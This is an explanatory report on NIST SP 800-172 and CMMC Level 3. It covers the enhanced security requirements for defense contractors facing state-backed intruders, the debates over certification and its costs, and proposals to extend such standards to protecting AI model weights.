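# NIST SP 800-172 and CMMC Level 3: enhanced security requirements against state attackers

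## Controlled information, state attackers and the three certification levels

NIST SP 800-172 is a catalogue of security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified US government information and can expect attacks from skilled, well-funded intruders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, published it in February 2021 to supplement the more basic requirements in SP 800-171. CMMC Level 3 is the highest level of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which the US Defense Department uses to check its contractors' security. To reach Level 3, a contractor must meet all of SP 800-171 plus 24 requirements that the department selected from SP 800-172, and government assessors do the final check.

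The department now also calls itself the Department of War, including in its recent documents. It suspended Level 3 requirements on 13 July 2026, and its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* bars program managers from calling for a Level 3 assessment during the suspension.

### Why unclassified files are worth stealing

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that its holders must still protect. The Department of War's *About CMMC* takes its definition from a government-wide regulation, which sets two conditions. First, the government, or someone acting on its behalf, must have created the information or possess it. Second, a law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or permit an agency to restrict how people handle or share it. Therefore, a drawing that a contractor produces for an Army program may well be CUI, but the contractor's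 own payroll is not, even if it is confidential.

An executive order of November 2010 created the category of controlled unclassified information. Before that, the executive branch used more than 100 different markings for such information, the Department of Defense (2024) noted when it issued the rule that set up CMMC. The inconsistent markings left some information poorly protected and kept other information from people who should have had it.

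For example, a machine shop with twenty employees might make one steel fitting for a missile. The prime contractor, the company that holds the government contract, sends the shop an engineering drawing marked as CUI. The drawing gives the part's dimensions, the permitted error on each, the alloy, and the heat treatment that hardens the metal. The shop cuts the part and sends it with the drawing to a specialist heat-treatment firm, so three companies now hold the file.

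The shop is invented, but Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, described the same situation to a House subcommittee on 18 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, she said that companies like hers are often told to share only what a supplier needs, but that nobody can trim an engineering drawing without losing details the supplier needs to make the part. She added that some drawings will always exist on paper on the shop floor. Other witnesses complained that agencies mark CUI inconsistently, so a firm ends up securing a whole package of files to protect a few. The witnesses pay for this protection and have a reason to want less of it, but their complaint closely resembles the one the executive order was supposed to settle sixteen years earlier.

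A thief who copies the drawing gets the results of someone else's testing, including which alloy survived, how precisely to cut the part, and how to heat-treat it, but learns nothing about the missile's guidance or targets. A rival manufacturer can use these results to skip the failed attempts, and an engineer designing defenses against the missile can start to work out what loads it tolerates. One drawing has limited value, but a missile has many parts and many suppliers hold the drawings for them, so a patient collector can piece together much of the design without breaking into a classified network.

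The Defense Department therefore worries more about the total loss than about any one file. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Model Overview* (2024) warns that the combined loss of such information can erode American technical advantages, and that attackers target small subcontractors in the lower tiers of the supply chain as well as large prime contractors. It estimates that over 220,000 companies handle protected contract information, of which about 212,700 are prime contractors and only about 8,300 are subcontractors. The department could include only the subcontractors it knew of, so the actual number of companies in the lower tiers, where the machine shop sits, is probably much larger.

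The same overview cites an estimate by the Council of Economic Advisers that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. The figure covers all industries and types of attack, so it does not isolate the cost of stolen defense drawings.

### The advanced persistent threat

NIST's name for the attacker at issue is the advanced persistent threat (APT). The definition dates from a NIST publication of March 2011, and the Defense Department copied it into its own rule, which stands in the eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the government's online edition of federal regulations. It has several parts:

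- **Means.** The adversary has "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources", and can combine several routes of attack, including hacking, physical entry and deception.
- **Aims.** It tries to establish footholds in the target's computer systems and extend them. From there it can copy information out, impede a mission or program, or simply get into position to do either later.
- **Persistence.** It pursues its aims repeatedly over a long period, adapts to whatever the defenders do, and is determined to keep up the level of contact that it needs.

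The definition isn't limited to governments, so a rich and patient criminal group could qualify. In practice, people mostly use the term for groups that work for states, since few others would spend months attacking a company that makes missile fittings.

The last part of the definition matters most for what follows. An ordinary criminal who finds the machine shop's systems locked will try another company, but an APT keeps trying because it wants this drawing, or the shop's email account so that it can write convincingly to the prime contractor. It might send the shop a false request for a quotation, take over one employee's computer, and then do nothing noticeable for weeks. If the shop discovers this and wipes the computer, the attacker comes back by another route, having learned something about how the shop reacts.

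SP 800-171 sets the baseline for a contractor's defenses. It covers "nonfederal systems", meaning computers that belong to organizations such as companies and universities rather than to the government. Revision 2, the version that CMMC uses, has 110 requirements in 14 families, including access control, staff training and physical protection. Contractors must limit access to authorized users, require more than a password from anyone who logs in over the network, encrypt CUI on mobile devices, keep logs that tie each action to a person, and test their plans for responding to an incident. Much of this is ordinary good practice for an IT department.

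Such measures stop many attackers but do less against one who has taken over an employee's account and behaves roughly as that employee would. NIST wrote SP 800-172 for cases where that kind of attacker is likely, which it describes as critical programs and high-value assets.

### From self-declaration to certification

The Defense Department required contractors to follow SP 800-171 well before CMMC existed. A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012 (DFARS is the department's supplement to the federal procurement rules), requires any contractor that handles CUI to implement the 110 requirements. But the department mostly did not check compliance and relied on the bidder's word. Each contractor wrote a system security plan describing how it met each requirement and a plan of action for those it had not yet met. SP 800-171 set no deadline for completing the plan of action, so a company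 could carry the same gaps from year to year.

From November 2020, an interim rule required contractors to score themselves and post the result in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. The top score is 110, and a score could be up to three years old. The Department of Defense also reserved the right to send its own assessors from the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), a unit of the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees the department's contracts. By October 2024, according to the department, DIBCAC had assessed 357 entities, including the major prime contractors. The department expected about 8,350 medium and large entities to need an outside assessment at Level 2 alone, too many for government staff to assess.

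Recent cases show how inaccurate self-scores could be. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) reported that Logzone agreed in June 2026 to pay roughly $500,000 after it had given itself a nearly perfect score that a department audit found wildly inaccurate.

A larger settlement followed on 3 November 2026, when ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over work for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that between 2018 and 2024 the companies went for long periods without a system security plan and submitted inaccurate assessments. It also alleged that for part of that time they stored engineering and manufacturing documents, the same sort of files as the machine shop's drawing, with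 a cloud provider without making sure that the provider met the required standard.

The two cases show that a false score could remain in place for years and that the law could punish it only afterward. Two cases are too few to show how common inflated scores are. The ILC case rested on the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that bill it based on false statements. A settlement resolves allegations without proving them, and the government did not point to a specific breach in the ILC case.

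The department announced in 2019 that it was developing CMMC to move away from what it called "self-attestation". The first version had five levels. After some 750 public comments and an internal review, the department replaced it with a simpler version in November 2021, before the program had properly started. The new version cut the levels to three and allowed more self-assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026).

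Two rules gave the revised scheme legal force. The program rule, Part 170 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, was published on 15 October 2024 and took effect on 16 December. It defines the levels, requirements and assessments, but it could not by itself make any company comply, because contracts fall under a different title of the code.

The second rule, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), came out on 10 September 2025. It lets the department write a CMMC level into a solicitation and forbids contracting officers from awarding the contract to a bidder without a current status at that level or higher. The bidder needs that status for each of its information systems that will handle protected information under the contract. Contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products are exempt.

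The contract rule took effect on 10 November 2025, starting a four-phase rollout with one year between phases. Phase 1 introduced self-assessments. Phase 2 was to add outside assessments at Level 2, Phase 3 was to make Level 3 a regular condition of award where it applied, and Phase 4 was to extend the scheme to all applicable contracts.

### The three levels and who checks them

A company's level depends on the information it handles under a given contract. Level 1 covers federal contract information, which is information not intended for public release that the government provides or a contractor generates under a contract, excluding simple payment details. Companies that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) need Level 2. SecurityWeek describes Level 3 as protecting critical CUI against advanced persistent threats.

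The program rule divides Level 2 according to who does the checking, which makes four possible results:

| Status | Information | Requirements | Who checks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (Self) | Federal contract information | 15, from a federal procurement clause | The contractor | Every year |
| Level 2 (Self) | CUI | 110, from SP 800-171 Revision 2 | The contractor | Every three years |
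| Level 2 (C3PAO) | CUI | The same 110 | A private assessment organization | Every three years |
| Level 3 (DIBCAC) | Critical CUI | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | DIBCAC, after a private organization has passed the 110 | Every three years |

A single accreditation body, under contract to the Defense Department, authorizes private companies called C3PAOs (CMMC third-party assessment organizations) to carry out Level 2 certification assessments. A contractor chooses and hires its own C3PAO from a public marketplace, much as a company hires its financial auditor. At Level 3, the contractor does not choose its assessor, because DIBCAC's assessors work for the government.

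At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. Levels 2 and 3 allow a company to pass conditionally with some requirements unmet, but it must close the gaps within 180 days, whereas the old system allowed open-ended plans. Level 1 allows no gaps.

Levels 1 and 2 added hardly any security requirements, because existing contract clauses already contained the 15 requirements of Level 1 and the 110 of Level 2. At those levels, CMMC changed how the department checks whether companies have met them. At Level 3, the department also added new security requirements.

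A contractor can confine the protected information to an enclave, a separate part of its systems, and seek certification at the contract's required level for that part only. A company that wants Level 3 must already hold a final Level 2 certificate from a C3PAO for exactly the same set of systems.

The department's program office decides which level a contract needs. For a subcontract, the prime contractor or the next company up the chain decides under the same regulation. The machine shop with the missile drawing would thus learn its level from its customer, and the heat-treatment firm from the machine shop.

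## Four views of what Level 3 certification is worth

A contractor with a Level 3 certificate has convinced its assessors that it meets the basic requirements and the 24 enhanced ones from SP 800-172. People disagree about how much this should reassure the Defense Department. Few of them discuss Level 3 by itself. Most argue about CMMC as a whole or about the private assessments at Level 2, and some of their arguments are weaker when applied to Level 3.

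### Some contractors should assume that the intruder is already inside

The case for Level 3 starts from a limit of SP 800-171. Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021) wrote in SP 800-172, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, that the basic requirements "are not designed to address the APT". When NIST released the publication, Ron Ross, its lead author and a NIST computer scientist, said that some attacks are undetectable and that companies expecting the next hack "someday down the road" may already be suffering it.

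If Ross is right, a contractor that spends its whole budget on keeping intruders out has no defense left once one gets in. His team therefore combined three strategies. Penetration-resistant architecture means limiting an attacker's ways to get in and stay in. Damage-limiting operations means looking for intruders who get in anyway and restricting what they can reach in the meantime. Designing for resiliency and survivability means building systems that keep working through an attack and recover from it.

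Suppose an attacker takes over an engineer's account at a prime contractor that holds the drawings for a whole missile. A well-divided network might keep that account from opening drawings the engineer doesn't need. Analysts might notice the account copying files at odd hours. If staff then have to shut down infected machines, clean backups let the other engineers keep working.

Ross and colleagues also meant the enhanced requirements to protect the integrity and availability of information, whereas SP 800-171 mainly protects its confidentiality. An intruder who secretly changes one dimension on a drawing could cause parts to fail without stealing anything.

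ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, considers this realism the new idea in the publication. Its *Novel Ideas From NIST for Fighting APTs* credits NIST with admitting that "security teams cannot always stop an APT", though they can hinder and expose one. Exposure also helps other companies learn to recognize the same methods. A contractor deciding whether Level 3 is worth its own money would probably not count that benefit. ISACA has a stake in the program because it runs the body that credentials CMMC assessors.

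Ross himself claimed only that the safeguards help keep damage to a minimum. That claim is hard to test, because a theft from a certified company would not refute it.

He also expected few organizations to need everything in the catalogue. NIST let federal agencies choose among the enhanced requirements according to their missions and risks, but the Defense Department chose one set of 24 for every Level 3 contractor. This makes assessments easier to compare but loses some of the tailoring Ross described, so a supporter of Level 3 has to defend the department's selection as well as NIST's catalogue.

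The 2024 program rule left Level 3 assessments to DIBCAC. Its director, Nick DelRosso, described them as "a gate for contractors supporting the department's most critical systems", according to Szoke (2026), in *DIBCAC training strengthens defense industrial base*, an article from the agency that runs the center. He did not say that private assessors would do the job worse. The case for reserving the assessments to government is that DIBCAC, unlike a C3PAO, is not paid by the contractor it assesses, and that its staff can specialize. At a training week in Denver in April 2026, they worked through scenarios on threat hunting, in which analysts search for intruders that automatic alarms have missed. And because Level 3 covers only the most critical programs, a government unit might be able to handle the workload, though it could not at Level 2.

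### Passing an assessment and stopping an attacker are different things

An assessor checks whether a defense exists and works as the contractor describes. The attacker takes no part in the assessment and can spend the following months looking for anything the contractor did not describe.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said in September 2026, "Compliance doesn't equal security." *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that she called compliance a check of where a company stands at one moment, and said that security has to be continuous and keep up with the threat. She was talking about CMMC in general, but her objection also applies to a Level 3 certificate, which lasts three years.

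The Cyber AB, the nonprofit that accredits the private assessors, agrees with much of this but wants to keep the assessments. In its response to the department's request for comments, The Cyber AB (2026) wrote that resilience "is decided by what happens every single day between assessments". After passing a DIBCAC assessment against the 110 basic requirements itself, the organization noted, among other difficulties, that new software or cloud services can create unmonitored entry points unless changes are strictly controlled.

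It also described a perverse incentive to put off improvements, because a contractor that makes a significant change to a certified system must pay for a complete new Level 2 assessment. Level 3 requires a Level 2 certificate for the same systems, so the problem would affect Level 3 contractors too. They would then be slower to respond when attackers change methods.

Paperwork is another reason for doubt. The Cyber AB reported writing risk assessments to fit the wording of the requirements and the keywords that assessors looked for. A well-worded document shows that somebody understood the requirement, but it is weaker evidence that the night shift would act on an alarm.

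People who share these doubts often favor threat-led tests, in which testers imitate an attacker against live systems to see whether the defenders stop them. The Cyber AB asked the department to add penetration testing, a related check in which outside specialists try to break in, as a way of "proving that controls stand up against a real adversary". It also wanted contractors to rehearse incidents in live simulations and actually restore their systems from backups. It warned that without affordable testers this would become one more cost.

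In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a policy research organization, compared several ways to enforce security at AI companies. They similarly included independent government penetration tests only in the one they rated as able to defend against states. That approach also has inspections and legal penalties, so the rating doesn't show how much the tests contribute.

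A reasonable defense of assessments is that they check the requirements one by one, while testers who get in with one stolen password may never look for other weaknesses. Testers also work for only a few weeks under agreed rules, whereas a state can keep trying for years, so passing a test doesn't prove that a contractor could withstand a state attack either. It is harder to decide which result to believe when a contractor passes the assessment but fails the test.

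### Certification drives out suppliers and buys too little security

The department's current leaders think that CMMC harms the defense industry it is supposed to protect. When they suspended the next phase in July 2026, Davies spoke of "prohibitive compliance costs", and Michael Duffey, the under secretary responsible for acquisition, complained of firms "drowning in peacetime paperwork". Lopez (2026), in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, also reported Duffey's broader argument that the rules exclude startups and small manufacturers when the department needs more production. A shortage of assessors adds to the problem. According to MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* (2026), Davies said that delays and costs were pushing small businesses to opt out of defense contracts.

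The strongest form of this argument is also about security. If the only firm that can heat-treat a missile fitting stops taking defense work, the military may not get the missile, however well everyone protects the drawing. The cost estimates behind the complaint come from the federal Small Business Administration. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2, DOD CIO Says More* reported that they run to several hundred thousand dollars per certification.

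Davies also thinks the money goes to the wrong place. CMMC protects data, and she objected that it does nothing to make a manufacturing line resilient. An attacker who could not read the machine shop's drawing might still stop its milling machines.

Universities, which also do research for the department, have a related complaint. Jarret Cummings of EDUCAUSE, a higher education IT association, wrote that managing and documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures themselves. Cummings (2026), *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, argues that with less paperwork, institutions could spend more on reducing risk.

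Small suppliers want something narrower than the officials do. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told the House hearing in November 2026 that "the answer is not to lower the bar; the threat is real". MeriTalk reported that he wanted agencies to mark controlled information more accurately, so that fewer companies would have to meet the requirements. He and another witness also proposed secure online workspaces, where a small firm could use a drawing without building its own system to store it. Allison Giddens, the Georgia manufacturer, feared losing specialists such as heat-treatment firms if they could not meet the requirements.

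These complaints fit Level 3 less well than Level 2, because the officials focused on small and new businesses and on private assessments. Even so, National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) reported that Duffey ordered contracting officers to remove Level 3 requirements from solicitations that already had them.

The Cyber AB replied that the department has only three ways to learn whether contractors protect its information. It can take their word, inspect them itself, or rely on accredited outsiders. The organization argued that taking their word had already failed, even with the threat of lawsuits, and that the government could not inspect so many companies. It concluded that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification".

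Its explanation of why self-assessment fails is convincing. When IT staff report a gap, their managers may think they are reporting their own poor work. The Cyber AB admitted that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed.

The organization pointed out that removing the assessment saves the assessor's fee and some preparation, but contractors must still implement the 110 basic requirements, which account for most of the expense. The department's leaders have not really answered this. Cummings, who has no stake in defending assessors, agreed that self-assessment would leave those costs in place. He added that self-assessment would expose universities to lawsuits even when they had tried in good faith to comply, and asked for legal protection for those that had.

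The Cyber AB also pointed out that about 80% of the private assessment companies are small businesses that have largely met the same 110 requirements. But these companies sell expertise in the requirements, so a machine shop would probably find the work harder. Thomas Graham of Redspin, an assessment company, made the case from the customers' side. Redspin surveyed contractors after the suspension, and 75% saw value in Level 2 beyond eligibility for contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Redspin, The Cyber AB and the assessors they speak for all depend on the program for business.

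Davies has conceded that the department still has to work out how to prove that its contractors follow the rules. The dispute is narrower for Level 3, since The Cyber AB praised DIBCAC's work and objected only to extending it to the whole industry.

### AI developers and the defense standards

Companies that build advanced AI models face some of the same attackers. These companies' most valuable files are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Some people want to extend the defense standards to protect weights, and others think the existing standards are far from adequate.

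Congress has taken the first approach. Its annual defense law, enacted in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, including model weights. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must, as far as feasible, draw on NIST's 800 series and extend existing programs such as CMMC. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, counted the section among its successes in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

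NIST argues that existing frameworks are a sensible place to start because the security of an AI system is closely intertwined with the security of the computers and networks it runs on. Stealing a model's weights, like stealing a technical drawing, requires access to an account, a server or an employee. NIST has therefore begun writing voluntary AI overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, its large catalogue of controls for federal systems, to particular uses. One of the two officials who presented the project in *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) also co-wrote SP 800-172.

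Congress seems to have thought CMMC insufficient. The law starts from CMMC, but for the most capable systems it requires protection similar to that of national security systems, the government systems that do military, intelligence or classified work. NIST's standards do not apply to those systems unless the officials responsible for them approve, so the law aims beyond what Level 3 was written to provide.

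Critics of the existing standards think the gap is large. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND proposed a five-step scale of protection for model weights, with the top step, Security Level 5 (SL5), meant to withstand the most capable states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo called for a national program to reach SL5, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. That proposal makes sense only if companies cannot reach SL5 by filling gaps in the standards they already have.

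In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart and five co-authors assume the attacker is a state operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. They think that most controls from existing high-security standards are necessary, but that some of what SL5 needs departs significantly from current practice. They warn that for some requirements "private-sector approaches may be insufficient" and the government may have to help.

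*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an overlay on SP 800-53, the same catalogue NIST uses. But its planned baseline is the Defense Department's cloud requirements for classified information, and its physical security comes from the standards for rooms where people handle intelligence secrets. It covers facilities, hardware and workforce first because a company cannot add these at short notice. The standard addresses a larger problem than a contractor does when it puts its drawings in a separate, well-guarded part of its network.

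Mitch and colleagues raised another objection to borrowing from defense procurement. A rule imposed through government contracts binds only companies that want those contracts, and if the rule is too strict, more companies may avoid them. Section 1513 has this limit because it covers AI that the department acquires. A developer that never sells to the department could hold equally valuable weights and have no obligations to it.

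### Where the views part

Four questions separate these positions.

1. **Are these the right defenses?** Ross and colleagues think that critical programs need defenses against an intruder who has already got in. Davies worries that the scheme neglects the machines that make the weapons. If the department chose the wrong 24 requirements, stricter assessment would not help.
2. **Can anyone verify them?** DIBCAC's role assumes that trained government assessors can tell whether a defense works. Those who favor live tests doubt that anyone can without attacking it. Someone could accept all 24 requirements and still think the certificate a poor guide to whether they would stop a state.
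3. **Are they worth the cost?** This depends on how many suppliers leave, and on how much of the expense comes from the assessment rather than from the defenses themselves. The answer for a large prime contractor may differ from the answer for a machine shop.
4. **Do they transfer to model weights?** NIST and the critics both build on SP 800-53. They differ over how much an AI developer would have to add, and whether a company could do it without the government.

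## Which enhanced requirements the Defense Department adopted

The February 2021 edition of SP 800-172 contains 35 enhanced requirements, and the Defense Department adopted 24 of them for Level 3. A Level 3 certificate therefore does not cover the other 11, which include some of the measures aimed most directly at undetected intruders. The department also set values that NIST had left blank in many of the requirements, such as how often to run a test. Those values largely determine how demanding the requirements are.

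### How NIST tied each requirement to an attacker

Ross and colleagues derived the enhanced requirements from SP 800-53, NIST's larger catalogue, and grouped them into the same 14 families as SP 800-171. Four families (audit, maintenance, storage media, and physical protection) have no enhanced requirements. Each entry states the requirement, then discusses how an organization might meet it without adding obligations, and then labels the defensive strategy and the expected effect on the attacker.

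Penetration-resistant architecture is the most common strategy label, on 19 of the 35 requirements. These include some planning as well as technical barriers. Damage-limiting operations is on 13, which are mostly day-to-day work such as training, threat hunting and incident response. Cyber resiliency and survivability is on only seven, some of which call for continual changes to the system so that attackers can't rely on what they learned earlier. Four requirements have two labels.

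NIST calls the five broad effects on the attacker redirect, preclude, impede, limit and expose. Redirecting an attacker means steering it toward harmless targets or persuading it to give up. Precluding an attack means making sure it has no impact, for example by deleting malware before anyone can use it. Impeding an attack makes it slower, more expensive or confined to a small area, and limiting it reduces how much damage it does and for how long. Exposing an attacker means finding out what it is doing, and ideally telling other likely victims.

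NIST splits these into 15 narrower effects. One of them, "exert," forces the attacker to work harder, so it may abandon the attack or use up techniques it was saving for a better target. Even a well-funded state might care about losing those techniques, because defenders can learn to recognize a technique once they have seen it.

The requirement for an incident response team is labeled with the strategy of damage-limiting operations and with effects in four of the five categories. For example, if the team finds an intruder on an engineer's computer at a prime contractor, it can contain the attack by cutting the computer off from the network, and it can remove the malware so that the attacker has to break in again. Acting quickly shortens the incident and reduces the damage. Afterward, the team studies what the attacker left behind, which helps it spot the same methods next time.

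The labels are the catalogue writers' predictions and don't include measurements of how much each requirement helps. Ross and colleagues warned that no effect is complete, "even those with names that suggest completeness". The department also adopted two requirements that, by NIST's labels, have no direct effect on the attacker. One is to use advanced automation and analytics to support analysts, and the other is for the contractor to document its security choices.

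The labels were also meant to help agencies choose requirements. Ross and colleagues advised organizations to ideally balance their selection across the three strategies and to aim for as broad a set of effects as possible.

### The 24 requirements and their parameters

Many of NIST's requirements contain blanks, called organization-defined parameters, for details such as a frequency, a deadline or a list of systems. The federal agency, not the contractor, normally fills them in, and NIST asks it to coordinate the values with the contractor because some depend on how the contractor has built its systems. The Defense Department instead set the same values for every Level 3 contractor in its regulation.

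The table paraphrases the list in section 170.14(c)(4) of the program rule, as it appeared in the eCFR on 8 June 2026. The rule uses longer requirement codes, such as AC.L3-3.1.2e, where AC stands for access control, L3 for Level 3 and the final "e" for enhanced. The last column abbreviates NIST's strategy labels.

| No. | What the contractor must do | Value the department set | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
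| 3.1.2e | Give access to its systems only to equipment and other resources that it owns, provides or issues | No blank | Penetration |
| 3.1.3e | Control how information moves between connected areas with different security policies | "Secure information transfer solutions", without naming any | Penetration |
| 3.2.1e | Train staff to recognize and respond to deception, APTs, breaches and suspicious behavior | On hire, after a significant cyber event, and at least annually; update the training at least annually | Damage |
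| 3.2.2e | Include practical exercises based on current threats, with feedback to trainees and their supervisors | All users, with exercises tailored to general, specialized and privileged users | Damage |
| 3.4.1e | Keep an authoritative record and store of approved system components | No blank | Penetration, resiliency |
| 3.4.2e | Detect misconfigured or unauthorized components automatically, then fix them | Remove them or quarantine them | Penetration |
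| 3.4.3e | Use automated tools to keep a complete, current inventory of components | No blank | Penetration |
| 3.5.1e | Make systems prove their identity to each other cryptographically before they connect | Systems and components, "where possible" | Penetration |
| 3.5.3e | Block components from connecting unless they are known, authenticated, properly configured or in a trust profile | No blank | Penetration |
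| 3.6.1e | Run a security operations center | Around the clock; staff may be remote or on call | Damage |
| 3.6.2e | Maintain a cyber incident response team | Deployable within 24 hours | Damage |
| 3.9.2e | Protect systems if adverse information emerges about someone with access to CUI | No blank | Damage |
| 3.11.1e | Use threat intelligence in assessing risk and designing defenses | At least open or commercial sources, plus any that the department provides | Damage |
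| 3.11.2e | Hunt for threats that evade existing defenses | Ongoing at irregular intervals, or when indications warrant; organizational systems | Damage |
| 3.11.3e | Use advanced automation and analytics to help analysts predict and identify risks | No blank | Damage |
| 3.11.4e | Record the chosen security solution, the reasons for it and the risk determination | No blank | Penetration |
| 3.11.5e | Assess how well its security solutions address the current threat | At least annually, or on relevant threat information, or in response to an incident | Damage |
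| 3.11.6e | Assess, respond to and monitor supply-chain risks to its systems | No blank | Penetration |
| 3.11.7e | Write a plan for managing those risks | Update at least annually, and on relevant threat information or in response to an incident | Penetration |
| 3.12.1e | Conduct penetration tests with automated tools and human experts | At least annually, or when significant security changes occur | Penetration, damage |
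| 3.13.4e | Isolate systems and components | Physically, logically or both | Penetration, resiliency |
| 3.14.1e | Verify that nobody has tampered with software | Security-critical and essential software | Penetration |
| 3.14.3e | Include specialized equipment in the scope of the requirements, or put it on separate networks | Internet-connected devices, industrial equipment, government-furnished equipment, restricted information systems and test equipment | Penetration |
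| 3.14.6e | Use outside threat information to guide intrusion detection and threat hunting | At least open or commercial sources, plus any that the department provides | Damage |

Sixteen of the 24 requirements have blanks for the department to fill in. In five of those, its wording leaves most of the choice to the contractor. For example, one accepts either physical or logical isolation. In NIST's discussion, logical isolation includes separating traffic by software on a shared network, while full physical isolation can mean dedicated machines with no connection to other networks. Both could meet the requirement, but an attacker would face very different obstacles.

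### What would change if contractors chose the values

The department's values look like administrative details, but some requirements would mean very little without them.

NIST requires a security operations center, the staff and tools that monitor a company's systems, to operate for a period the agency specifies. Its discussion notes that only some centers run all day, every day. If contractors could choose the period, one could staff its center only during weekday office hours, and nobody would look at alerts from a Friday evening intrusion until Monday morning. The Defense Department requires round-the-clock operation but allows remote or on-call staff, so the person responsible overnight may not be watching the alerts as they arrive.

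Penetration testing is similar. A Level 3 certificate lasts three years, so a contractor free to set its own frequency could test only once per certificate. The department requires a test "at least annually or when significant security changes are made to the system". Read literally, the "or" might let a contractor skip the annual test if it tested after a major change, although "at least annually" suggests that the department didn't intend this. The parameter for the supply-chain plan uses "and", which avoids some of the ambiguity.

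Level 3 already requires the penetration tests that critics of CMMC ask for. However, NIST's discussion of the requirement allows the contractor's own staff to carry out the test if they are skilled and objective and all parties agree on the rules beforehand. A contractor could therefore meet the requirement with a much gentler test than the critics have in mind.

The third example concerns factory equipment. NIST requires certain systems either to come within the scope of the enhanced requirements or to sit on separate, purpose-specific networks, but leaves a blank for which systems. A contractor could name its office printers and leave out a computer-controlled milling machine, even if the machine stored the dimensions of a missile part. Ross and colleagues noted that such equipment can hold controlled information and can also be used to launch attacks on ordinary computers. Much of it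 cannot support modern security features.

The department's list includes industrial and test equipment, which closes that gap and partly addresses Davies's complaint that CMMC neglects manufacturing lines. But a contractor can meet the requirement by moving a milling machine to a separate network. That makes the machine harder to attack, but doesn't guarantee that production would continue after a successful attack.

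Under the program rule, "organization-defined" means defined by the contractor, except where the department has set the parameters. Even where NIST's assessment guidance leaves the timing open, "periodically" means at regular intervals of no more than a year.

### Training staff and checking suppliers

Two of the 24 requirements concern training. The first covers how an APT might approach an employee, including through emails, websites, advertisements and direct contact outside the workplace. Ross and colleagues suggested teaching people to recognize suspicious emails and to be careful with portable devices in insecure places. The department requires this training for new employees when they join, and for everyone each year and after a significant cyber event.

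The second requirement adds practical exercises. An employer might send staff an unannounced fake email with a link that records who clicks, then tell those people and their supervisors the result. NIST recommends informing senior managers of failures by staff in critical roles. NIST left blank which roles must take part, and the department chose all users, with different exercises for different jobs. Including everyone matters because an intruder rarely needs to start with an important account. A purchasing clerk who opens fake requests for quotation may be an easier way in than an engineer who holds the drawings.

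NIST expects training to make attacks take more work and be easier to detect. The second effect seems more dependable in a large company, where an attacker needs only one person to click. One report of the email is enough to detect the attack if somebody acts on it.

The two supply-chain requirements cover risks to the contractor's own computer systems from the hardware, software and services it buys, not defects in the missile parts it buys. The risks NIST lists include counterfeit components, theft, tampering, malicious code, and poor manufacturing or development practices at a supplier. For example, a contractor might buy a counterfeit router from an unfamiliar reseller or install an update from a software company that an attacker has broken into.

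One of these requirements is to assess, respond to and monitor such risks. The other is to write a plan for managing them, which the department requires the contractor to update at least once a year. According to NIST's discussion, the plan should cover identifying the risks, choosing measures against them and tracking whether the contractor carries those measures out.

Neither requirement defines when a supplier is too risky to use, so a contractor could identify a weak supplier, document some modest precautions and keep buying from it. This may be unavoidable, since a company that makes specialized weapons may have only one source for some of its software. But without such a limit, the requirements will do more for a contractor that already takes supplier risk seriously.

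### The eleven requirements that the department left out

The department did not adopt these requirements from the 2021 edition:

- Two authorized people must approve critical or sensitive operations (3.1.1e), which NIST calls dual authorization.
- Automated tools must manage passwords on systems that do not support stronger login methods (3.5.2e).
- The contractor must carry out enhanced screening of individuals and periodically reassess their access to CUI (3.9.1e).
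- System components must be diverse enough to slow the spread of malicious code (3.13.1e).
- The contractor must make changes that introduce some unpredictability into its operations (3.13.2e).
- It must use technical and procedural means to confuse and mislead attackers (3.13.3e).
- It must distribute and relocate certain functions or resources (3.13.5e), so that an attacker has trouble finding them.
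- It must monitor its systems continually for anomalous or suspicious behavior (3.14.2e).
- It must periodically refresh selected systems from a known, trusted state (3.14.4e).
- It must review its storage regularly and remove CUI that it no longer needs (3.14.5e).
- It must verify that critical software, firmware and hardware work correctly (3.14.7e), in some cases by mathematical proof.

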